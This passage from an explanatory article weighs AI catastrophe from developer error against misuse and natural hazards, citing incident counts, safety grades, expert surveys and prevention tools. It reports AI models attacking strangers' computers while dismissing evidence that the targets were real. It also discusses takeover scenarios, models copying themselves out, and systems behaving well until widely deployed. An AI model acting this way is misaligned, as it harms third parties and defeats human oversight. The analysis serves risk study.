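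The company also revised its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that the targets were real. It said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' stated beliefs. Both explanations involve a human mistake, since the attacks could not have reached anyone if the environments had been isolated. The revision is a reason to treat a developer's first account of its own mishap with caution, even when the developer is trying to be open.

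### Incident counts

Case studies cannot show whether such mistakes are becoming more common. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The annual total was below 100 until 2022. A broader monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

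The two totals differ so much because the organisations collect incidents differently. Human editors check each entry in the AI Incident Database, which makes it more reliable but slower. It also favours English-language news and prominent cases. The OECD uses software to search news reports in many languages. Editors also keep adding incidents from past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), so a recent total may still rise.

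Neither total measures incompetence. The AI Incident Database includes developers' errors but also deliberate acts, such as a fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering. Recorded incidents rose by 55 per cent between 2024 and 2025, but incidents per use fell if AI use grew by more than that.

The counts also miss mistakes that nobody reports, so a developer that publishes its errors can look less competent than one that hides them. Anthropic's training error would probably have remained unknown if the company had not disclosed it. Stanford HAI found that leading developers became less transparent in 2025, with their average score on one index falling from 58 to 40 out of 100. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries they assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing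 near misses.

### The companies' grades

Another approach is to grade companies' safety practices without waiting for a mishap. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, does this in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

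| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | F | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D- | F |
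| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The "existential safety" grade covers a company's plans for keeping very advanced AI under control, its monitoring of its own systems, and its support for safety research. No company scored above a D+. Of the eight companies that also appeared in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), only Meta improved. The changes among the top-scoring companies are too small to mean much, since the institute added two indicators and one expert in the meantime.

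Some of the findings concern governance more than technical skill. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's own safety advisory group, and the institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can stop a release against the executives' wishes. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if they came close to certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that voluntary safety was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable. Dropping such a promise reflects a decision to accept more of a known danger rather than a lack of skill, and a company may make that decision because its rivals will not stop either.

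The grades are expert opinions, and nobody has shown that they predict accidents. The institute cannot verify what companies tell it and acknowledged that it often cannot distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. The panel works independently of the companies but includes some of their prominent critics, such as Krueger, who called their lack of progress "scandalous". The best grade in the industry also does not rule out a serious and fairly basic mistake, since Anthropic received it and, eight weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, disclosed that its models had attacked strangers' computers.

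### Staff who left

People who work at these companies can see things that outside graders cannot. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, which prompted Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction. Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. Hubinger defended Anthropic's efforts but did not dispute that the danger was grave, so the two disagreed mainly about whether anyone can work on such systems responsibly.

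David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports that month, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson was well placed to compare what OpenAI published with what it did. However, outsiders cannot check his general judgement about culture, or the company's general assurance, in the way that Redwood Research could examine a specific training error.

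Resignations are also a biased sample. Employees who think their company is careful have less reason to leave, and their decision to stay rarely makes the news, while unhappy employees may keep quiet to protect their jobs or shares. Public criticism of employers by two senior people shows that some well-informed staff have the concern, but not how many do.

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, went further in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Whether the departure of safety-minded employees would make AI development less reckless depends on what they achieve by staying. If managers overrule them whenever it matters, these employees lend the company credibility without making it safer, and leaving would end that. But if they find faults that others would miss, the company would become less competent without them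 and might carry on at the same speed. Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic assume that careful staff have some influence.

### Does quick repair show competence?

Kendiukhov lists mishaps like these to suggest how badly humanity might handle a more dangerous system. The mishaps can also support a more hopeful reading, because every complex industry makes mistakes, and high-reliability organisations stand out partly because they notice and correct theirs. OpenAI began withdrawing its update within three days of completing the release, explained the failure within a week and changed its procedures.

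But the speed of repair depended heavily on who could see the fault. Millions of people were talking to GPT-4o and reading Grok's posts, so OpenAI and xAI learned of the problems almost at once. Nobody outside Anthropic could see its training rewards or test transcripts, and the errors there lasted through several models or for several months. A quick repair is therefore good evidence that a company can fix faults its users complain about, but much weaker evidence that it would find a fault in a system it uses only internally, or a fault that does no visible harm until later.

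The repairs also relied on conditions that might not hold for a more powerful system. OpenAI had an earlier model to return to, Amazon had a copy of Grigorev's database, and xAI could turn Grok off without resistance. Some harm was still permanent, since people had already read the posts and may have acted on the advice. But the companies and their users survived and could learn from what had happened, which would be impossible after an existential catastrophe.

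For this reason, the mishaps cannot be used to estimate the chance of an existential outcome. They are evidence about the first factor in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula, the probability that a catastrophe starts, because they show that leading developers make elementary errors and sometimes release a system before they understand it. They provide almost no evidence about whether a catastrophe would then spread worldwide or end in extinction. Even a thousand more harmless mishaps would not show that the danger is small, because the next system may be able to do things that none of the earlier ones could.

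Developers could give better evidence about their competence by recording how long each hidden error lasted and whether it happened again. Anthropic's record on chains of thought is discouraging, since it found one error that exposed them but missed a larger one that did the same. A company whose hidden errors became rarer and shorter as its models grew more capable would have a much stronger claim to be learning.

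## Is it more likely than deliberate misuse or a natural catastrophe?

Humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, which suggests that the risk of extinction from them is low. There is no comparable record for advanced AI, so estimates of its danger rely mostly on judgement. Most published estimates still rate an AI catastrophe as much more likely than extinction from natural causes. It is less clear whether an unintended AI catastrophe is more likely than one caused by deliberate misuse, and some disasters would involve both accident and misuse.

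### The natural record

A researcher could estimate the danger from nature by listing asteroids, volcanoes, exploding stars and so on, and adding up the risks. But the list might leave something out. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoided this problem by starting from the length of time that people have survived every natural danger, known or unknown. If the annual risk of extinction is m and does not change, the probability of surviving T years is

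(1 − m)ᵀ

They used the expression e^(−mT), which gives almost the same answer when m is small. Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been

(1 − 1/14,000)²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000006

or less than one in a million. This is the chance of such a long record if the risk were that high, not the chance that the risk is that high. But few people would believe in a rate that makes human survival a one-in-a-million fluke. The table also gives two less cautious limits, one of which uses the longer record of the whole genus *Homo*.

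| Record | Annual risk | Chance of surviving so long | The same risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | Less than 1 in a million | 0.7% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 10% | 0.01% |

These are upper limits, so the true risk could be much lower.

One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. Any species that studies its past has survived long enough to do so, however dangerous its world, so a long record might reflect luck. To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled how long a species might take to develop science. In a very dangerous world, the few species that succeeded would mostly have done so unusually early, before something killed them, and would have short records, unlike humans. In the simplest model, the limits at most double, even if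 science normally takes far longer than 200,000 years to appear.

The objection holds if science always takes nearly the same time to develop, because every species able to ask the question would then have a long record of survival and would learn nothing from it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found a nearly fixed time implausible, because the pace of human development has varied so much. Some African communities were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

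Other evidence is consistent with these limits. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least five kilometres across strike about once every six million years, and the vast lava eruptions that geologists link to mass extinctions occur 20 to 30 million years apart. Smaller supervolcanoes may erupt as often as every 17,000 years, but people in South Africa thrived before and after the worst eruption of the past two million years.

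The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Natural disease may not be one of them, because air travel could spread an outbreak that would once have died out in one valley. The limits are also for extinction, and are little guide to the risk of a natural disaster that permanently destroyed civilisation but left survivors, because civilisation did not exist for most of those 200,000 years.

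They do not apply to new technology. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest natural rate in the table. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, but it shows how easily a human-made risk could exceed the natural one.

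AI's safe record so far is only weak evidence that it will stay safe. The space shuttle flew safely 24 times before Challenger broke apart on the 25th flight. Developers also keep replacing their AI systems with more capable ones, so the record of earlier systems may not apply to later ones.

### Ord's estimates for the century

The philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote the paper on natural extinction, estimated in his 2020 book *The Precipice* how likely each human-made risk is to cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

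| Source | Chance over a century |
|---|---|
| All natural hazards | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology and dystopias | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |

Ord's figures for human-made risks are his own judgements, since there is no equivalent of the fossil record from which to calculate them. He warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* suggests that some might be wrong by a factor of 10 or more.

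Even with errors of this size, AI would still rank above natural catastrophes. If Ord's estimate for AI were 50 times too high, the true figure would be 0.2 per cent, still 20 times his estimate for nature. His ranking of AI above engineered pandemics is much less secure. If his estimate for AI were three times too high and his estimate for pandemics three times too low, the two would swap places.

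Neither of those figures measures only error or only malice. By "unaligned AI" Ord mainly meant a system that seizes control against its makers' wishes, which would usually result from incompetence. But he also mentioned deliberate misuse of AI as a threat, and the forum post could not establish whether his 1 in 10 estimate included it. His estimate for engineered pandemics covers more than terrorism, because he also worried about well-meaning scientists who make germs more dangerous in order to study them.

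Ord also took seriously the possibility that people would create a danger nobody had yet described. His estimate for such unforeseen risks is more than 30 times his estimate for nuclear war. Such a danger would begin as what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues called an unseen or latent risk, although someone could later exploit it on purpose.

Ord reviewed his estimates in a February 2024 talk, published as *The Precipice Revisited*. He gave no new numbers, but said of the old ones that "none of them have moved that far". He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For AI, he saw changes in both directions. Language models had learned a great deal about human values from their training text and were not inherently agents that pursue goals, and governments had begun to take the danger seriously. But the largest technology companies had joined the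 race, and he feared they would push laboratories into riskier releases. Developers have since turned language models into capable agents, as he expected they could, which weakens one of his reasons for reassurance.

Other forecasters have given lower estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) cites a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent. Specialists and skilled general forecasters often disagree about AI by a factor of about ten, but even 0.3 per cent would be 30 times Ord's estimate for natural catastrophes.

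### Accidental and deliberate destruction

A simple calculation suggests why error might be a greater danger than malice. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, imagined a world of 10 billion people, 500 of whom have a "doomsday button" that would destroy civilisation. Each of the 500 has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that none of them does so is

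0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

so the chance of disaster is more than 99 per cent per decade, although nobody wants it and each person is 99 per cent likely to avoid the mistake.

The calculation assumes that the accidents are independent. If the only possible cause were a single fault shared by every button, such as a bad electrical part, the chance of disaster would be just 1 per cent. The calculation also assumes that one press is enough and that nobody can cancel it. Most mistakes by AI developers would not count as a press, because a mistake counts only if it releases a system that is able to destroy civilisation and that nobody can stop afterwards.

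The chance of disaster also depends on the number of buttons. With nine, one for each company in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, it would be about 9 per cent per decade. It would rise as computing became cheaper and more groups could build dangerous systems.

The risk of deliberate extinction depends less on how many people could cause it than on how many would want to. Torres argued that someone who set out to cause extinction would have to accept their own death and want everyone else to die too. Most terrorists and states want land, power or political change, and these goals require people to survive. Torres found no notable group that met both conditions. The 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who killed themselves in 1997 did not try to kill everyone else. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoped to start a world war but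 expected its own members to survive.

However, safeguards work better against accidents than against people who try to get around them. If a cover over each of Torres's 500 buttons prevented all but one in 1,000 accidental presses, the chance of an accidental disaster would fall from 99 per cent to about 0.5 per cent per decade. But if each person also had a 1-in-10,000 chance per decade of wanting to press the button, and would lift the cover to do so, the chance of a deliberate disaster would be about 5 per cent, ten times as high. These extra numbers are invented, but they show that malice could be the greater danger in a world that had become good at preventing accidents, even if malicious people were very rare.

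A deliberate attacker can also choose the worst available outcome. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, in every environment where people live. An attacker who wanted extinction would try to reach survivors on remote islands, while an accidental chemical leak would reach them only by chance.

Careless AI development could accidentally produce a system that looks for survivors and plans around safeguards as a human enemy would. Most other accidents don't create such an adversary, so arguments that accidents rarely cause extinction apply less well to AI.

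Deliberate misuse is also more plausible when the outcome is permanent tyranny rather than extinction. Few people want everyone to die, but many rulers would gladly have made their rule impossible to overthrow. If obedient AI systems replaced the soldiers and officials a dictator now depends on, a government could deliberately cause an existential catastrophe by making its rule permanent. Comparing only the risks of extinction therefore makes misuse look less likely than it is.

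History does not show whether accidents or deliberate attacks are worse. Aum Shinrikyo's attack killed 12 people, while a laboratory mistake in the 1970s may have led to the swine flu pandemic of 2009. Ord described credible investigations as about evenly split on whether the virus that causes COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. If it did, one research group's error may have killed more than 25 million people. But states have deliberately killed tens of millions in war. Neither the past accidents nor the past attacks involved an agent more capable than the people trying to stop it.

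### What surveys of researchers found

Most surveys ask how likely an AI catastrophe is, and few ask what would cause it. An early exception, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), asked 135 researchers to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. In three of the scenarios, misaligned systems took control of the future. The remaining options were deliberate misuse, a war made worse by AI, and "other".

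Among the 75 researchers who replied, the median total for the three takeover scenarios was 50 per cent. The medians for the individual scenarios, including misuse, were between 10 and 12.5 per cent. The typical respondent therefore thought that a takeover by misaligned AI was at least four times as likely as misuse to be the cause. But the researchers disagreed widely. For every scenario, including misuse, at least one of them gave a probability of 70 per cent or more. Their median confidence was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

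The result also depends on how the survey defined misuse. It counted deliberate harm as "misuse" only if it did not happen in a war that AI had brought about. Counting all deliberate violence together would give malice a larger share. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* defines misuse much more broadly, as every existential risk that comes from human decisions rather than from autonomous AI. *Overview of transformative AI misuse risks* even includes "reckless deployment without adequate safeguards", which this reference treats as a risk of incompetence.

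In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a newer, larger study. Over three rounds, they asked 272 experts to estimate the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause a catastrophe within five years. The experts gave one estimate assuming companies and governments carried on as they were, and another assuming they took practical, cost-effective precautions. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could change their own.

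| Risk | Carrying on as now | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | About 17% | 7% |

In the table, weapons and cyberattacks are the clearest example of misuse, and misalignment is the clearest example of unintended harm. The experts gave misuse a slightly higher figure, which seems to reverse the 2021 result. But the gap is small compared with the uncertainty: the 95 per cent confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks alone runs from 15 to 27.5 per cent. The experts also rated only risks in their own specialities, so different people supplied the two figures.

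More importantly, the two surveys covered different kinds of disaster. Saeri and colleagues counted a disaster as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy. A severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. Misuse could easily be the more likely cause of a disaster on that scale within five years, even if misalignment is more likely to cause a permanent one later.

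*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* sets out the missing step. If Q is the probability that humanity avoids permanent loss after a catastrophe, then

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without a catastrophe)

The last term covers cases such as a gradual, permanent loss of control with no single disaster. Suppose, using invented values for Q, that one in 1,000 misuse catastrophes and one in 100 misalignment catastrophes are irreversible. If the last term is zero, the experts' figures give an existential risk of 0.02 per cent from misuse and 0.17 per cent from misalignment. Swapping the two values for Q would reverse the order. The experts did not estimate Q, so we cannot tell from their answers which danger is more likely to be existential.

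The experts may also have been too pessimistic in general. Some volunteered for the study, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to volunteer. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do.

For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models in November 2026 which of four causes was most likely to lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The models chose loss of control in 88 per cent of answers, a competitive race in 10 per cent and organisational failure in about 1 per cent. They almost never chose malicious use. This is poor evidence about the real danger, because the models had learned from human writing on the subject. In 18 per cent of their explanations, they referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The result is better evidence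 that published writing about AI extinction concentrates on loss of control.

The four causes come from Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, in which they can overlap, but the models had to choose one. The low share for organisational failure therefore does not mean that carelessness is unimportant. None of these surveys covered how much of the danger from misaligned AI comes from poor skill or care, so they compare misuse with unintended catastrophe as a whole, not with the part caused by incompetence.

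### Misuse is already common

Criminals already use AI on a large scale. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and November 2026. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were of a familiar kind, though faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

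Qiao and colleagues describe other cases, including criminals who imitated the voices of senior American officials to get access to accounts and money. They judged the evidence of fraud and cyberattacks strong, but their evidence about existential risks came mainly from tests of models' capabilities and from expert opinion.

They also cite the OECD's count of incidents and hazards reported in the media, which rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025 and passed the 2025 total in the first eight months of 2026. Like other incident counts, it mixes deliberate harm with unintended failures, so it cannot show that misuse is growing faster than error.

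Most of these attackers want money and would gain nothing by killing every possible victim, so the frequency of misuse does not imply that it is the likelier route to extinction. Their crimes show that people quickly put new AI abilities to harmful use and that safeguards often fail to stop them. An attacker who wanted extinction would benefit from the same weaknesses but would also need much greater abilities. In the tests that Qiao and colleagues reviewed, leading models carried out multi-stage attacks on undefended practice networks but could not yet complete a whole attack on a well-defended target without help.

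The number of people with those abilities is growing. Ord observed that very few people want to use a catastrophic biological weapon, but that as more people become able to make one, the chance that the group includes someone who wants to use it rises. If one person in a million wanted to, a group of 1,000 capable people would have a 0.1 per cent chance of including such a person, and a group of a million would have a 63 per cent chance. AI that gave everyone expert help could therefore make misuse much more dangerous even if nobody became more malicious.

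### When error and malice combine

Suppose a company releases a model without checking whether it can help design a pathogen, and a terrorist uses it to make one. Most surveys would class the attack as misuse because the terrorist intended the deaths. But the attack might have failed if the company had checked, so the catastrophe would also be a result of incompetence. Incompetence could also contribute to misuse through weak security, if a hostile group stole a model that its developer meant to keep private.

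Such cases make it impossible to divide the total risk neatly between error and malice. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent, with 5 per cent from error alone, 1 per cent from malice alone and 4 per cent from both together. Error then contributes to 9 per cent and malice to 5 per cent, which add up to more than the total. Survey respondents who had to choose one cause might attribute anything from 5 to 9 per cent to error, depending on how they classified the mixed cases. The highest-rated risk in the study by Saeri and colleagues also combined error and malice. They defined "dangerous capabilities" as abilities that could cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or ordinary failure.

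Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants is less likely to act against that user, but it is also more useful to someone who wants to do harm. They think developers could, in principle, reduce misalignment without increasing misuse. If developers don't, misuse could overtake unintended catastrophe as the greater danger as alignment improves.

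Malicious people can also be incompetent, like the state in Torres's example that misjudges how many missiles would cause a nuclear winter. Similarly, a government might attack an enemy's power grid with an AI system that it then could not stop. Such attackers could cause extinction without wanting it, so Torres's point that few people want extinction is less reassuring than it seems.

A natural event can also be the first step toward catastrophe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues noted that a country might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. An AI warning system trained without examples of such impacts could make the same mistake, and officials who had learned to trust it might have only minutes to decide whether it was right.

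## Does it need different prevention from misuse and natural hazards?

A developer who might cause a catastrophe by mistake can react to a warning, which an asteroid cannot, and would rather avoid the catastrophe, whereas a terrorist will look for a way round any obstacle. A timely warning might therefore be enough to prevent the mistake, but that depends on the developer. Developers who do not know of a danger have to discover it, those who should have noticed it need better habits, and those who know of it and carry on need somebody else to intervene.

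### Natural hazards: find them early and prepare

By late 2025, astronomers had found about 40,000 asteroids whose orbits bring them near Earth, including roughly 95 per cent of those at least a kilometre across, which could do damage worldwide. NASA estimates that about 25,000 near-Earth asteroids are at least 140 metres across, big enough to devastate a region. Astronomers had found fewer than half of these by then. NASA plans to launch NEO Surveyor, a space telescope built for the search, in 2027.

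An asteroid is much easier to deflect if astronomers find it early. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into the small moon of an asteroid and shortened the moon's orbit by about 33 minutes, which showed that such a push works. Suppose that engineers could change a dangerous asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second. On a simple straight-line estimate, 20 years (about 630 million seconds) would move it

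0.01 m/s × 630,000,000 s = 6,300 km

or about the radius of Earth. With only one year's warning, they would have to push 20 times as hard.

More observation can also settle whether there is a danger. In February 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at about 3 per cent, and within a week new measurements had cut it to nearly zero. Researchers cannot settle arguments about AI this way, because they have no equivalent of the laws of motion to predict how a system that nobody has built yet will behave.

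Nobody can stop a supervolcano from erupting, so people can only prepare, for example by storing food. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing for the United Nations, found that governments mostly prepare for disasters of known frequency and manageable severity. They judged these preparations unfit for the worst cases and recommended looking for "circuit-breaker" actions that slow or halt a disaster while it is still growing. An AI equivalent might be a tested procedure for cutting a data centre off from the internet.

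### Misuse: keep dangerous tools from people who mean harm

Chin grouped measures by whether the harm is intended. To prevent deliberate harm, companies can check who their customers are, detect and disrupt malicious use, protect their models from theft, and provide evidence that their safeguards work. Governments can regulate AI as they do other technologies with both peaceful and military uses. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues added combating extremism, which reduces the number of people who want to do harm.

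Most of these measures are designed for dangers from outside the company. An identity check, for example, would not stop an authorized engineer from reversing the sign of a reward by mistake.

Developers have so far planned more explicitly for misuse than for their own mistakes. Bengio and colleagues summarised the frontier safety frameworks in which 12 companies explain how they will manage severe risks. All 12 frameworks cover some form of misuse, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Only three, from Google DeepMind, xAI and the South Korean company Naver, list misalignment or loss of control by name. Six others cover related abilities, such as automating AI research or acting without supervision.

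The two kinds of prevention can also conflict. A company that discovers its model can design a pathogen should keep the details from terrorists, but other developers need to know enough to check their own models. One compromise is a confidential report to a regulator, who can warn other developers without publishing the method.

Other measures help prevent both misuse and loss of control. Strong security stops thieves from taking a model and may stop the model from copying itself elsewhere. A test of a model's hacking ability is useful whether the attacker is a criminal using the model or the model itself.

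### Six tools against incompetence

Chin listed only two measures for unintended harm: holding people accountable and analysing the causes of AI failures. Both begin after something has gone wrong, so they can help prevent an existential catastrophe only if people apply them to smaller failures first.

Other tools work earlier, but none suits every kind of developer. Developers who are willing to ignore a test result can proceed anyway, and penalties don't help anyone find a danger that is still unknown.

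| Tool | Unseen risk | Negligence | Recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | Helps, if somebody can imagine the danger | Helps a little, by making a danger harder to overlook | No help |
| Capability thresholds | Little help, since they cover only abilities someone thought to test | Helps | Helps only if an outsider enforces them |
| Staged release | Helps, because few people meet the surprise | Helps | Little help, since the developer can skip stages |
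| Near-miss reporting | Helps | Helps | Helps only if reports reach someone who can act |
| Independent audit | Little help | Helps most | Helps if the auditor can publish or block a release |
| Insurance | No help, since insurers cannot price an unknown danger | Helps | Helps if the law requires cover |

*Horizon scanning* is a regular search for dangers that nobody has identified yet. A laboratory might collect surprising research results, ask specialists how each could lead to serious harm, and assign someone to test the most worrying ideas. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues stressed that the organisation must also ensure that warnings reach decision-makers.

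A scan can miss even a danger that specialists already discuss. Stauffer and colleagues asked experts which of the 302 hazards in an official catalogue could grow into a global catastrophe, and ended up with ten. They noted that the catalogue did not seem to include the kind of AI hazards that existential risk researchers write about, so they had to add AI separately.

*Capability thresholds* are levels of ability at which a developer promises to act. Safety frameworks usually express them as "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use. The developer has to choose a test, a score that counts as dangerous, and a response. It also needs a margin, because a model may improve between tests. If a score of 60 is dangerous and models have gained up to 15 points between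 tests, the developer should act at 45.

Developers should choose these numbers before training, when they do not yet have an expensive finished model to sell. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, so the commitments have changed what companies do. But unlike rules for aircraft and nuclear plants, the frameworks seldom state how large a probability of disaster would be acceptable. There is also no established way to check, before a release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

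In a *staged release*, a company gives a model to a few people before releasing it to everyone. It might start with its own testers, then add selected customers through an online service, then the public. It should publish the model's weights (the connection strengths learned in training) last or never, because it cannot recall downloaded copies.

Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000. Testers who hold 1,000 conversations have only a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. If selected customers then hold 100,000 conversations, it is almost certain to appear, and the company can withdraw the model before hundreds of millions of people use it. A limited release does not help with a system that can do damage inside the laboratory, or one that behaves well until it has wide access.

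*Near-miss reporting* lets developers learn from one another's narrow escapes. Suppose that five companies use similar methods, and that each has a 10 per cent chance per year of noticing a certain dangerous fault. A company that relied on its own experience would probably wait years to discover it. If all five shared what they found, the chance that they would learn of it within a year would be

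1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

or 41 per cent. The report has to say what failed and why nobody was hurt, since the answer may be luck. Someone then has to check whether other companies have the same fault and follow up with those that do.

An *independent audit* can examine a model or the company's compliance with its own rules. A useful auditor needs access to training records, unreleased models and staff, and a fee that does not depend on the verdict. Audits compare practice with a known standard, so they work well against negligence but less well against dangers for which no standard exists. Bengio and colleagues warned that finding no fault does not show that the risk is low, because even specialist teams who attack a system to find its weaknesses often miss some, especially when their access is limited.

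*Insurance* makes a company pay now for a possible future loss. If a developer has a 2 per cent chance per year of causing $1 billion of damage, a fair annual premium is $20 million before the insurer's costs. A precaution that halved the risk would save the company $10 million a year, which would give it a financial reason to take the precaution. A reckless company would have to pay more and might find no insurer at all, which would keep its product off the market if cover were compulsory. But no insurer could pay for human extinction, so premiums, like lawsuits, don't account for that risk.

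### Who can stop a reckless developer?

A safety culture, in which staff report their own mistakes and managers welcome bad news, makes all six tools work better. High-reliability organisations depend on it. But it cannot protect the public from managers who hear the bad news and go ahead anyway.

In September 2026 *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the story was based on company emails showing that executives had called for faster testing, which then took place without adequate security checks. If the story is accurate, staff had already raised the problem, so more horizon scanning would not have helped. They needed the authority to delay the work,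 or a regulator they could take their concerns to.

People with the authority to call a halt also need the technical means to do so. For dangers that could spread widely and be hard to reverse, Qiao and colleagues recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities before release and keep the ability to hand control back to people, reduce what the system can do, restore an earlier version or shut it down. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues went further and suggested that people may sometimes need to give up an accident-prone technology altogether for a safer one.

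An employee with the authority to call a halt can be fired, and a board may care more about the share price than about safety. Regulators and courts are less exposed to these pressures but know less about the system. They need information early enough to act, but the developer they might punish usually has most of it.

### Blame and concealment

The threat of blame gives people a reason to avoid causing harm. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues supported making it more blameworthy to create or hide a catastrophic risk, but warned that blame often motivates concealment, which can create new risks or make existing ones worse. They concluded that accountability has to be enforceable in practice.

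A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a company discovers a dangerous fault. If it reports the fault, it pays a cost D in fines and lost sales. If it conceals the fault, it pays a larger cost H, but only if someone finds out, which happens with probability q. A company that cares only about money will report the fault if

D < q × H

If reporting a problem costs a developer $50 million and a discovered cover-up costs it $200 million, it will report only if the chance of discovery is above 25 per cent. If the regulator cuts the cost of reporting to $10 million, that threshold falls to 5 per cent. Audits and whistleblower protection raise the chance of discovery, while harsher penalties raise the cost of a discovered cover-up.

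In American aviation, for example, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able since 1976 to report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. If a pilot breaks a rule by mistake and reports it promptly, the regulator will usually waive the penalty. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

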